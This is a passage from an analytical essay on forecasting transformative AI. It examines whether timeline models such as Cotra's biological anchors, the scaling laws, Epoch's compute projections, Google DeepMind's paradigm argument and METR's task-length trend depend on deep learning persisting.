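Cotra says that her distribution over compute is "conditioned on 2020 architectures and algorithms", and that by default she expects a transformative model to look much like the networks of that time. Not every input depends on this assumption.

| Input | Does it depend on deep learning? |
|---|---|
| Computing done by a brain, over a lifetime or by evolution | No. These are estimates about biology. |
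| Allowance for designs less efficient than nature's | Mostly. Cotra judged it partly by how well the networks of 2020 performed. |
| Number of parameters and amount of data | Yes. Both extrapolate from existing networks. |
| Horizon | Partly. Any trial-and-error method needs feedback, but the long horizons follow from the inefficiency of gradient descent. |
| Price of computing | No, provided the winning method runs on similar chips. |
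| Spending | Partly. Investors pay for what works, and lately that has been deep learning. |
| Algorithmic progress | Yes. Cotra's main source measured it on image-recognition networks. |

The most important assumption is implicit in the horizon row. Cotra thought researchers were fairly unlikely to design by hand an algorithm that learns about as efficiently as a person, because gradient descent had gone decades without becoming dramatically more efficient. Byrnes expects researchers to find one. If he is right, the relevant figure is close to the lifetime anchor, which has a weight of 5%, and most of the rest of the table is irrelevant. So the weights already include a judgement that deep learning will persist. That judgement is reasonable given the record as of 2020, but the resulting date depends on it and so can't be evidence for it.

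Cotra gives a 10% chance that training with 2020 methods would take more compute than even the evolution anchor suggests. She could see someone defending 25%, but not 50% or more. One of her reasons is that AlphaStar was far more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons, even though she estimates that its entire training used less compute than one second of evolution. She also thinks developers could improve on natural selection fairly easily by simulating smaller populations and giving clearer signals of success.

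In that 10% of cases, she assumes that transformative AI doesn't arrive this century, which she calls a somewhat conservative assumption. The 80% chance by 2100 therefore comes entirely from the other 90% of cases, where the chance is about 89%. Raising the 10% to 25% would lower the overall chance by 2100 to 67%. Raising it to 50% would lower the chance to 44% and move the median past 2100.

This allowance covers a future in which nothing works for a very long time. It doesn't cover a future in which deep learning keeps improving and something better overtakes it. Cotra did consider breakthroughs that would turn an impossible training run into a feasible one, but she entered them under algorithmic progress, so a successor to deep learning and a better way of running deep learning look the same in the output. (She also defines the anchors by the amount of compute, so a successful simulation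 of evolution with no deep learning in it would count as the evolution anchor coming true.)

Cotra didn't conclude that an early arrival makes persistence certain, but someone who equates the anchors with deep learning will, as in the top row of the table on early arrival.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in 2021. He thought that AI's arrival depends on paradigm shifts, which no one can represent as a steady rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) explains the idea with aircraft, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900. A forecaster in 1900 who asked how much engine power existing designs needed to fly, and when engines that strong would be cheap, would have been measuring the wrong thing.

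Forecasts of this type had also failed before. The roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted human-level AI by comparing computers with brains, and his date passed without it. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky thinks Moravec went wrong by ignoring training. On this view, the compute needed for training lies somewhere between that of evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and that of childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as it can out of its experience. Yudkowsky expected new paradigms to move AI away from the evolutionary figure and towards the childhood one. Cotra estimates these at 10⁴¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, so moving even a quarter of the way would reduce the compute needed by about four orders of magnitude, equivalent to roughly 17 years at her rates of progress.

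He therefore expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He argued that if the methods of 2020 could produce AI only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. As Alexander describes it, AI comes early either because deep learning succeeds quickly or because somebody replaces it. This argument for a short timeline doesn't assume that deep learning will persist, but it also doesn't support claim (b), the argument from a short timeline to persistence, because it makes early arrival likely whether or not deep learning lasts.

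### Karnofsky's reply and what it does to the inference

Karnofsky agrees with much of this in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He says the model "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error on very long tasks, which he thinks is unlikely. He expects narrow systems to prove useful, attract money and data, and gradually become broader, with new designs along the way and no single decisive training run. He also grants that a breakthrough, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could produce transformative AI much sooner than Cotra's figures imply.

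He defends the model as a way to set limits on reasonable beliefs. Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing. They would also have had 40 years to find better methods. He would have trouble understanding someone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 below 25% or above 75%. For 2036, his limits are 10% and 50%.

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* states the argument more formally. If compute is the main bottleneck and laboratories are not much worse than nature at turning compute into intelligence, then human-level AI should arrive by the time laboratories can match nature's compute, and better methods can only make it arrive sooner.

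The bound is weaker than it sounds because it depends on which of nature's computations the laboratories have to match. Developers passed the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP years ago, and transformative AI did not follow. Karnofsky also lists ways the model could give too early a date. Some tasks may not be learnable by trial and error at any scale, or developers may be unable to set up enough attempts at the tasks that matter. Developers would then need a new method, which could come late. Karnofsky answers that the missing ideas would have to stay out of researchers' reach for several decades, which nobody can be confident of. His answer is close to Yudkowsky's either/or. Both men expect researchers to get around deep learning's weaknesses if they have to, and they differ mainly over how soon.

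But suppose the bound holds, and a new method can only hasten arrival. Then an arrival well before deep learning would have got there by itself is evidence that something else got there first. For example, suppose deep learning by itself has a 10% chance of delivering transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2055, in line with the 2020 forecast, and a better method has an independent 1% chance of delivering it each year from 2020. (The 1% is invented, and if both succeed in the same period, each is equally likely to have been first.) Deep learning then accounts for about 62% of all arrivals before 2055, but only 40% of those before 2036 and 75% of those between 2036 and 2055.

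On these numbers, early arrival is evidence against deep learning persisting, which is the opposite of claim (a). This is because deep learning depends on compute becoming cheap, which a better method might not require.

A defender of claim (a) can avoid this result by denying that a rival could be ready so soon. If the yearly chance of a better method is close to zero until the mid-2030s, deep learning accounts for nearly every arrival before 2036. Karnofsky takes a similar view. He calls a completely different paradigm "certainly possible", but in 2021 he saw no particular reason to expect one within 15 years. His support for persistence comes from that judgment, which he didn't derive from the biological anchors.

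### What turned out to be wrong

By 2026 a median in the 2050s looked far too late to most forecasters. In his review, Alexander says mainstream forecasts for AGI range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and he asks which of Cotra's inputs caused the error. He relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared forecasts from Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model with data from the research group Epoch AI. Most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Cotra's version.

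Growth in spending and the fall in the price of computing were both close to the forecasts. Neither forecaster allowed for longer training runs, which added a little to the error. The large error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%, so each year developers needed only a third as much compute for the same result. Effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year against a forecast of 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference.

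Cotra warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, and she relied mainly on a single 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, and found that the last needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, which means the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than that, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark and can't do so for transformative AI. Even the unadjusted trend is an efficiency gain of only about 68% a year. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become easy, and progress looks much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements.

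She had also entered a single value for the trend where a range would have been better. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised this choice and thought it made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the median forecast of 2026.

None of this changed the assumption about methods. The mistake was about how fast deep learning would improve. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the date for AGI moved to 2030. This is the case described earlier, in which timelines shorten a great deal without adding any support for the claim that deep learning will persist.

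The correction does change what an early arrival would show. If a better method still has the invented 1% chance a year, but deep learning has a 50% chance of succeeding within ten years, deep learning accounts for about 87% of arrivals in that period. Early arrival is now evidence for deep learning instead of against it, without any new information about its rivals.

The most accurate inputs, hardware prices and spending, depend least on deep learning, while the one that went wrong depends on it heavily. Alexander points out that this decisive input was one that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had mentioned almost in passing, while arguing that Cotra's model mostly restated Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing. If that argument had been right, the date would have been evidence nearly independent of any particular AI method. The biology made surprisingly little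 difference. Alexander finds that removing every anchor except the medium-horizon neural network, which extrapolates directly from the networks of 2020, barely changes the estimate.

Fast algorithmic progress also means that "current methods" keep changing. Six years of progress at the measured rate make training about 700 times as efficient, compared with about five times at Cotra's rate. Developers can't have gained that much without changing their methods. Deep learning as a whole has persisted since 2020, but developers have mostly replaced the particular methods on which Cotra conditioned her forecast with better versions.

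Alexander says that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had occurred by 2026. He considers the reasoning models of 2024 interesting but too small a change to qualify. This is modest evidence for persistence, since a shift could have happened and didn't. Suppose someone in 2020 thought that if deep learning were going to lose its lead, it would do so at a random moment in the next 20 years. Even on the assumption that it would lose its lead, they would have given it a 0.7 probability of keeping it for the first six years. Its survival therefore multiplies the odds on persistence by 1/0.7, or about 1.4, which raises a probability of 0.6 to 0.68.

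He goes further and says that Yudkowsky's either/or "turned out to be the first one", meaning that deep learning paid off quickly. That verdict is premature because the forecast was about AGI, which by his own account had not arrived. He also notes that the corrected date of 2030 matches the prevailing mood. But by his description, the people who still expected much later dates were mostly those who thought the current paradigm would fail. The corrected model and the prevailing mood agree because both depend on the assumption that it won't fail.

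## Scaling laws and Google DeepMind's case for the current paradigm

Cotra used a scaling law to estimate how much data a very large network would need. Other forecasters use such laws to predict how well larger networks will perform. The safety plans in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), openly assume that developers will keep using current methods. The paper cites scaling laws to defend this assumption.

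### What a scaling law measures

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers measure the model's error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a lot of text. They train many models of different sizes and fit a formula that relates error to size, data and compute.

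Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early scaling study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in 2020. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that error falls roughly in proportion to compute^−0.05, so using ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%. The trends held over six orders of magnitude. They aren't limited to transformers. Shah and colleagues point out that Hestness and colleagues had found similar curves in 2017 for translation, language modelling and image classification.

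Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their fits was

error = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/T^0.28

N is the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens. The 1.69 estimates the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too small a network and too little text. Training takes about 6 × N × T FLOP.

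Kaplan's team had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann's team advised them to increase model size and training data in equal proportion, and tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about the same compute.

The table starts with Chinchilla and increases parameters and tokens together. The last column converts the error back into the geometric mean probability of the correct token.

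| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted error | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 16.3% |
| 6 × 10²⁷ | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 17.3% |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 41 trillion | 820 trillion | 1.73 | 17.8% |

Between the first row and the last, compute grows about 340,000-fold and the avoidable part of the error falls by 85%. The probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from 14.4% to 17.8%. Those two probabilities are not enough to tell whether the larger model can run a laboratory.

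The last row is also very far outside the range of the experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, refitted the formula to data they reconstructed from one of Hoffmann's charts and got a floor of about 1.82. The two versions differ by about 0.04 in the first row and 0.11 in the last, where the refitted floor is higher than the error the original formula predicts.

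### From lower error to transformative AI

A forecaster who wants to get from a scaling law to a date for transformative AI needs three steps.

1. Compute, data and the efficiency of algorithms will keep growing.
2. Error will fall as the formula predicts.
3. Lower error will bring abilities that amount to transformative AI.

The assumption that deep learning will persist enters at step 3, which requires that deep learning can produce transformative AI and that no other method will do so first. Steps 1 and 2 could both be true even if another method produced it, because a language model's error can keep falling after a rival method has overtaken it. Step 2's only assumption about methods is that a particular way of training transformers will behave at enormous scale as it did at small scale. A date that depends on all three steps is therefore a conditional forecast, P(S|D) in the earlier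 notation, and gives no support to D.

People tend to call a failure at any of these steps "hitting a wall". Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned and Epoch published in September 2025, considers the possible failures separately. It finds little public evidence that the scaling laws themselves are breaking down. Journalists have reported a different problem inside the laboratories, where error keeps falling but performance on useful tasks disappoints. Epoch checked this with GPT-4.5, one of the first models known to be larger than GPT-4. It scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, which looks roughly normal given the usual gain of about 14% for each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch is persuaded that scaling is getting harder because of the money, power, chips and data it takes, but doesn't expect any of these to clearly stop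 the trend before 2030.

Step 3 has the least evidence behind it. Across models, training compute accounts for a little under half of the variation in GPQA scores (R² = 0.45). Epoch thinks that once models start to make progress on a task, more scaling usually brings more progress. But if models still do no better than chance, there is no trend to extend. Even when there is a trend, it gives only a rough date. Epoch thought AI might solve FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as early as 2027, but according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Epoch declared the hardest tier saturated in September 2026.

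Epoch doesn't take the last part of step 3. It says that nobody can predict from compute scaling when general intelligence will arrive, because we don't know how much compute it would take, whether today's benchmarks cover the tasks that are hardest for AI, or whether it would need major new algorithms. Anyone who cites Epoch's compute projections to support a date for AGI is adding that last part themselves.

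The scaling formulas of 2020 and 2022 describe a model's error in predicting text. Reasoning models are also trained by reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, which improves abilities that this error doesn't measure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, tracks an index that combines many benchmarks. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Forecasts based only on the older formulas would have missed much of this progress. Since deep learning produced it, the progress is evidence in favour of deep learning, but it also shows that a law fitted to one training recipe may tell us little about the next.

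### Can training runs keep growing until 2030?

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) examines the compute part of step 1. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, faster than the peak growth of mobile phone adoption (twofold a year) or human genome sequencing (3.3-fold). Epoch asked whether four possible bottlenecks would stop the trend, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, a jump similar to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

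| Bottleneck | Epoch's estimate for 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | the equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | delays between successive steps of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

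Epoch expected power to run short first. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100 chips, which need about 1,700 watts each, including cooling and supporting equipment, or 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long, which reduces the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama did, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States used about 20 gigawatts in 2024.

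The latency limit exists because gradient descent is sequential. Each batch of data has to pass through the network's layers in order, and the network has to be updated before the next batch can start. Larger batches reduce the number of updates, but beyond a certain size they stop helping much.

Latency and data are problems for deep learning in particular, but any method that runs on similar hardware needs power and chips. The half of the study about power and chips would therefore still apply if another paradigm replaced deep learning. It is also little evidence that deep learning will persist, because if the world has 100 million advanced chips in 2030, the inventor of a better method could use them too.

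The projection has held up reasonably well. *AI in 2030* puts the largest run of 2030 at about 10²⁹ FLOP, half the earlier figure, which amounts to a six-month delay if compute grows fourfold a year. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2023. Fourfold annual growth from there gives 5 × 10²⁶ by July 2025, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released that month. But Grok 4 was still the largest known run in July 2026, when a run on trend would have been four times as large. Laboratories rarely publish these figures, so there may have been a larger one. If Grok 4 was the largest, developers would have to increase compute about 3.8-fold a year from July 2026 to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, which is no faster than the earlier fourfold growth.

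The hardware for larger runs exists. The largest known data centre in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If those chips averaged 40% of their top speed for 100 days, they would do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the Grok 4 figure. Epoch AI found in June that the record capacity of a single site had been doubling every seven months since August 2024. Meta plans a site with the capacity of 3.7 million H100s for January 2028.

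Developers may use the machines differently. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the labs spend much of their compute on experiments to find better training recipes. It also notes that reviewers didn't judge Grok 4 much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

Some figures suggest that growth in computing power will slow later in the decade. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that compute might grow more slowly after 2027, once developers can't usefully make the runs any longer. A slowdown would also affect forecasts based on task length.

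Training compute can grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips only if training runs use a larger share of that stock. According to *AI in 2030*, a frontier run used about 2.5% of the stock in 2025, and the stock was growing 2.3-fold a year. If runs get no longer but their compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, a single run will occupy every AI chip in the world some time between 2030 and 2032. The compute trend can therefore plausibly last until 2030, but not for long afterwards, and a forecast that relies on it in 2035 needs another source of progress.

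### Where the gains in efficiency come from

Better algorithms are the obvious candidate. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Forecasters usually assume that this trend will continue steadily and that it applies equally to small and large models.

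Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains over those years, which the earlier estimate put at about 22,000-fold. They removed inventions one at a time from small models, and the ones they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other papers that the inventions they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold. Then they trained transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at several scales and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for most of the 6,930-fold gain they could explain for the largest models.

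A small difference in scaling exponents can produce a large difference in how much compute two methods need. Suppose two hypothetical methods perform equally well at some small scale, but one's error falls as compute^−0.05 and the other's as compute^−0.06. After a hundredfold increase in compute, the first method needs 2.5 times as much compute to match the second. After a millionfold increase, it needs 16 times as much. Shah and colleagues give a real case from computer vision, where transformers beat the older convolutional networks only after training on far more than the million images in the standard ImageNet collection.

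This makes the eight-month trend look less like a steady flow of small improvements, so anyone who extends it into the 2030s may be assuming another change as large as the transformer. Such a change could stay within deep learning, as the transformer did. But a better method from outside deep learning might also look unimpressive until somebody ran it at scale, so the lack of a visible rival today is weaker evidence that deep learning will persist.

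*AI in 2030* agrees that algorithms and compute are closely connected. It argues that the most valuable inventions are general methods that let developers use more compute, and that some evidence suggests developing these methods takes a lot of compute. If so, progress in algorithms may slow when growth in compute slows, which is when forecasters would want better algorithms to make up for the slowdown.

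### What Google DeepMind means by the current paradigm

Shah and colleagues assume that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way to make AI more capable "for the foreseeable future". They define it as increasing compute and data, using learning and search to turn these into abilities, and finding algorithms that do so more efficiently. They say deep learning has played a central role in the paradigm, and they also include in it what developers build around a model, such as access to software tools.

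This definition is broader than deep learning. Their examples of what would fall outside it are systems that hardly use learning, such as the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s, and emulations of scanned human brains. The brain-like learning algorithm that Byrnes expects would probably count as a continuation of the current paradigm, provided it learned from data and worked better with more compute. An argument that the paradigm will continue in this broad sense is therefore a weaker argument that deep learning will continue, and weaker still for LLMs.

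Google DeepMind's safety plans are narrower than its assumption that the current paradigm will continue. The plans focus on large general-purpose models trained by gradient descent, so a new learning algorithm could make many of them obsolete even if the assumption remained technically true.

They also limit their evidence to about five years, up to 2030, because they think that is how far ahead anyone can make informed estimates, although they expect the paradigm to last longer. The claim that deep learning will persist has no such end date. If transformative AI arrives in 2045, deep learning's dominance in 2030 will be only weak evidence that it lasts until then.

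They then name two objections, either of which would defeat the assumption if true. One is that progress in the current paradigm will almost stop before AI is capable enough to cause the severe harms they worry about. The other is that a new paradigm will replace the current one.

### The six claims

Against these objections they make six claims.

| Claim | Objection it answers | Main support |
|---|---|---|
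| 1. Growth in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency has driven progress in AI. | Wall | The record so far |
| 2. All three can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for five years. | Wall | Epoch's 2024 study, and past rates |
| 3. That growth will keep making AI meaningfully more capable. | Wall | Extension of the record in claim 1 |
| 4. The current paradigm has a large head start in expertise and capital. | Replacement | Spending and the workforce |
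| 5. While it keeps delivering, people have less reason to invest in alternatives. | Replacement | Claims 1 to 3, and the risk of stranded investments |
| 6. There is little evidence of a mature rival with similar promise. | Replacement | The authors' knowledge of the field |

Claim 1 is about the past, and they have a lot of evidence for it. Besides the scaling laws, they cite chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where general methods with plenty of compute eventually beat specialised ones. They also cite a test by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who took a network from 1989 that recognised handwritten digits and reduced its error rate by 60% using later techniques. Although machines also got faster, this improvement came from better ideas within the same family of methods.

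Claims 2 and 3 extend the past record into the future. For claim 2, Google DeepMind relies mainly on Epoch's study of the four bottlenecks and on seeing no clear evidence that progress in algorithms will depart from its past rate. For claim 3, it argues that after such a record it would be surprising if more compute and data stopped helping. It calls claim 1 "strongly supported" and finds solid evidence for claim 2, but only "reasonable support" for claim 3. Yet claim 3 is the most direct denial that deep learning will hit a wall, because developers could carry out the enormous training runs of claim 2 and get very little for their money.

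This argument is not circular, because it is ordinary induction from deep learning's record and does not depend on a predicted arrival date for AGI. It has the same weakness that Benson-Tilsen found in confident forecasts: "meaningful increases" in ability could continue for years without producing AGI.

Claim 4 has its own evidence. The cost of training frontier models grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, and Nvidia, the main supplier of the chips, grew about thirtyfold in five years. People enrolled in AI courses on the training website Coursera 6.8 million times in 2023 alone. Although investors and students were presumably responding to improvements in deep learning, this evidence adds to claim 1 because the investment itself gives deep learning an advantage. Once a company has the chips, the software and thousands of engineers who know how to use them, a rival has to overcome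 that advantage, whatever the company's reasons for acquiring it.

Shah and colleagues argue that because developers bought this equipment for the current paradigm, it will be hard to use as efficiently for other paradigms. Alexander's view, that laboratories could switch their computers to a new method almost at once, implies a much smaller head start for deep learning. The size of the advantage probably depends on the rival method. A new kind of neural network that needs the same matrix arithmetic could use nearly all of the equipment, while a method that needs different hardware could use very little. So claim 4 supports deep learning most strongly against very different methods and least against close relatives, some of which would count as deep learning anyway.

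A footnote to claim 4 mentions that Nvidia had overtaken Apple as the world's most valuable company, and treats Nvidia's share price as a noisy indicator for forecasting AGI. This does bring a forecast into the argument. The price partly reflects investors' belief that current methods will keep working, so it is a poor independent reason to think they will. But claim 4 does not depend on the footnote.

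Claim 5 depends largely on claims 1 to 3, as the authors say. If the current paradigm keeps improving, alternatives look risky and slow, and a company that switched would leave expensive equipment idle. The authors acknowledge the counterargument that as training costs rise exponentially, so does the reward for finding a cheaper method, but they still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research money. That is likely, though a small share of a very large budget might be enough to develop a rival.

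For claim 6, they say they know of no mature or even nascent alternative that comes close to competing. They admit that the argument is "not decisive", since history contains many paradigm shifts and they can't claim to know everything going on in AI. Their definition also makes the claim easier to defend, because it would count a new learning algorithm that used a lot of compute as part of the current paradigm, which leaves few serious rivals.

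### The case without the extrapolations

Claims 2, 3 and 5 depend on extending a trend. Without them, the past record, the head start and the lack of a visible rival still make a respectable argument against replacement by 2030, because a challenger would have to appear, prove itself at scale and win over an industry in very little time.

Deep learning's past progress can't rule out a later stall, so the objection that it will hit a wall remains unanswered. A stall would also weaken claim 4, because the head start is worth most while deep learning is still improving. If larger models stopped getting better, investors would have reason to look elsewhere, and engineers would start learning something new.

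As a rough illustration, suppose the probability of persistence starts at 0.6, as before, with 0.2 each for a wall and replacement. If claims 4 and 6 halve the odds of replacement relative to the other two outcomes, persistence rises to 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. If claims 2 and 3 also halve the odds of a wall, it rises to 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

The halving is a guess, and a generous one for anyone who expects transformative AI well after 2030, because a head start does not last indefinitely. It also risks double counting if the 0.6 already reflects deep learning's record. Still, the claims with separate support seem to raise confidence in persistence moderately. Much of the rest seems to depend on whether deep learning will keep improving until transformative AI arrives, which we cannot settle by learning more about rivals.

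### Timelines as a separate assumption

None of the six claims relies on AI arriving soon. Shah and colleagues treat timelines under a separate assumption, that they are uncertain. They count a timeline as short if "Exceptional AGI", a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, arrives before the end of the decade. They find this plausible but don't claim it is likely. In support, they cite the wide spread of published forecasts and the poor record of past attempts to predict AI. So they don't make claim (b), that deep learning will last because transformative AI is near.

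The two assumptions share some evidence. Google DeepMind's paper defends the paradigm by citing Moravec's observation that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster hardware. Its section on timelines cites the same 1998 work for the forecast that affordable machines would match the human brain in the 2020s. Both arguments use cheaper computing and forecasts, like Cotra's, that extrapolate deep learning. A reader who accepted the case for the paradigm and then took the short forecasts as further support for it would be counting some of the evidence twice.

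The same problem can arise between forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted mostly by language models under human direction, that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. They call these methods independent and think their agreement strengthens the signal. The methods are different, but the experts, traders and modellers have all been watching the same systems improve. Much of their agreement could come from that shared evidence, and if so, it would not show whether the improvement will last.

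### The argument for an "anytime" approach

Shah and colleagues use both assumptions to justify an "anytime" approach to safety. They want protective measures that developers could add quickly to the systems they already build, in case those systems become dangerous sooner than expected. Examples include training that covers the situations where a model tends to fail, and automatic monitors that need little compute and pass suspicious behaviour to monitors that need more.

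This is a version of claim (c), the case for preparing for current methods first. It requires only a real chance, even a low one, that current methods produce dangerous AI early. In the earlier worked example, the probability of early arrival through deep learning was 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30. Someone who assigns persistence a probability of only 0.2 still gets 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. A one in ten chance of facing severe risks with nothing ready is plenty of reason to prepare.

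Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as valuable if AI comes early. Suppose that an hour spent on current methods does 10 units of good if AI arrives early through deep learning and none otherwise, while an hour of foundational research does no good in that case and 1 unit otherwise. The two are equally valuable when the probability of AI arriving early through deep learning is 1/11, or about 9%. The real break-even point could be well above or below this, because some work is useful in both cases and because the first hours on a neglected problem tend to be more valuable than later ones. Still, 9% is far below 50%, so someone could favor work on current methods without believing that deep learning will probably persist.

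Sarma and colleagues reason similarly about policy. They observe that defence planners don't wait for agreement on how likely a crisis is before working out a response. Planners look for scenarios that are plausible, serious and in need of preparation, and early AGI from current methods fits that description for people who disagree widely about timelines.

Shah and colleagues also give a practical reason much like one of Christiano's: current methods are the ones researchers can already study. That is a sensible way to choose a research problem, but it isn't evidence that the problem will turn out to be the right one.

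The approach would also fare better if deep learning hit a wall than if a new paradigm replaced it. If deep learning hits a wall, much of the work loses its relevance, but the authors think the plan would fail "relatively gracefully", since AI would be less dangerous for now. If a new paradigm takes over, they would have to fundamentally rethink their plans, and they would have little time to do so if it happened early. In the worked example, the chance that transformative AI arrives early without deep learning is 4%. It is 12% for someone who thinks a better method has a 30% chance of producing transformative AI early if deep learning doesn't persist.

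Some research might help in those cases too. The authors' plan leaves out slower, more theoretical work, such as the mathematical study of idealised agents, but they think it deserves investment. The "anytime" argument justifies starting with current methods, but it doesn't settle how much effort should go to everything else, and Benson-Tilsen thinks the field has gone wrong on that question.

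## METR's task-length trend

Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, which gives little idea of when the model could do a person's job. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures something closer to job performance, the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a person. On METR's chart, that length has grown exponentially since 2019, and some of the best-known forecasts of short timelines extrapolate this trend.

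### How METR computes a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. They combined three tests because no existing one was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough to challenge the models of 2025 (Second Thoughts, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*). One contains 66 fragments of software work that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds. HCAST covers programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours each.

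METR recruits software engineers to attempt each task, usually about four times in total, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the 228 tasks in its early 2026 suite, sometimes because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure for those tasks instead.

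Each model then attempts each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, and a program scores the attempts. For each model METR fits a logistic curve,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

where p is the probability of success and t is the human time. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). An 80% horizon requires odds of 4 to 1, which gives 2^((a − 1.39)/b). If b were 0.6, say, the 80% horizon would be about a fifth of the 50% one, so a model with a 40-hour horizon would be reliable at the 80% level only on tasks of about eight hours.

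Finally, METR plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, which corresponds to a constant doubling time. METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line.

The measure also applies to a system regardless of how it works. A rule-based program or an emulated brain could attempt the same tasks and get its own time horizon.

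### The line so far

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates up to February 2026. The last row comes from a report in The Information, as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
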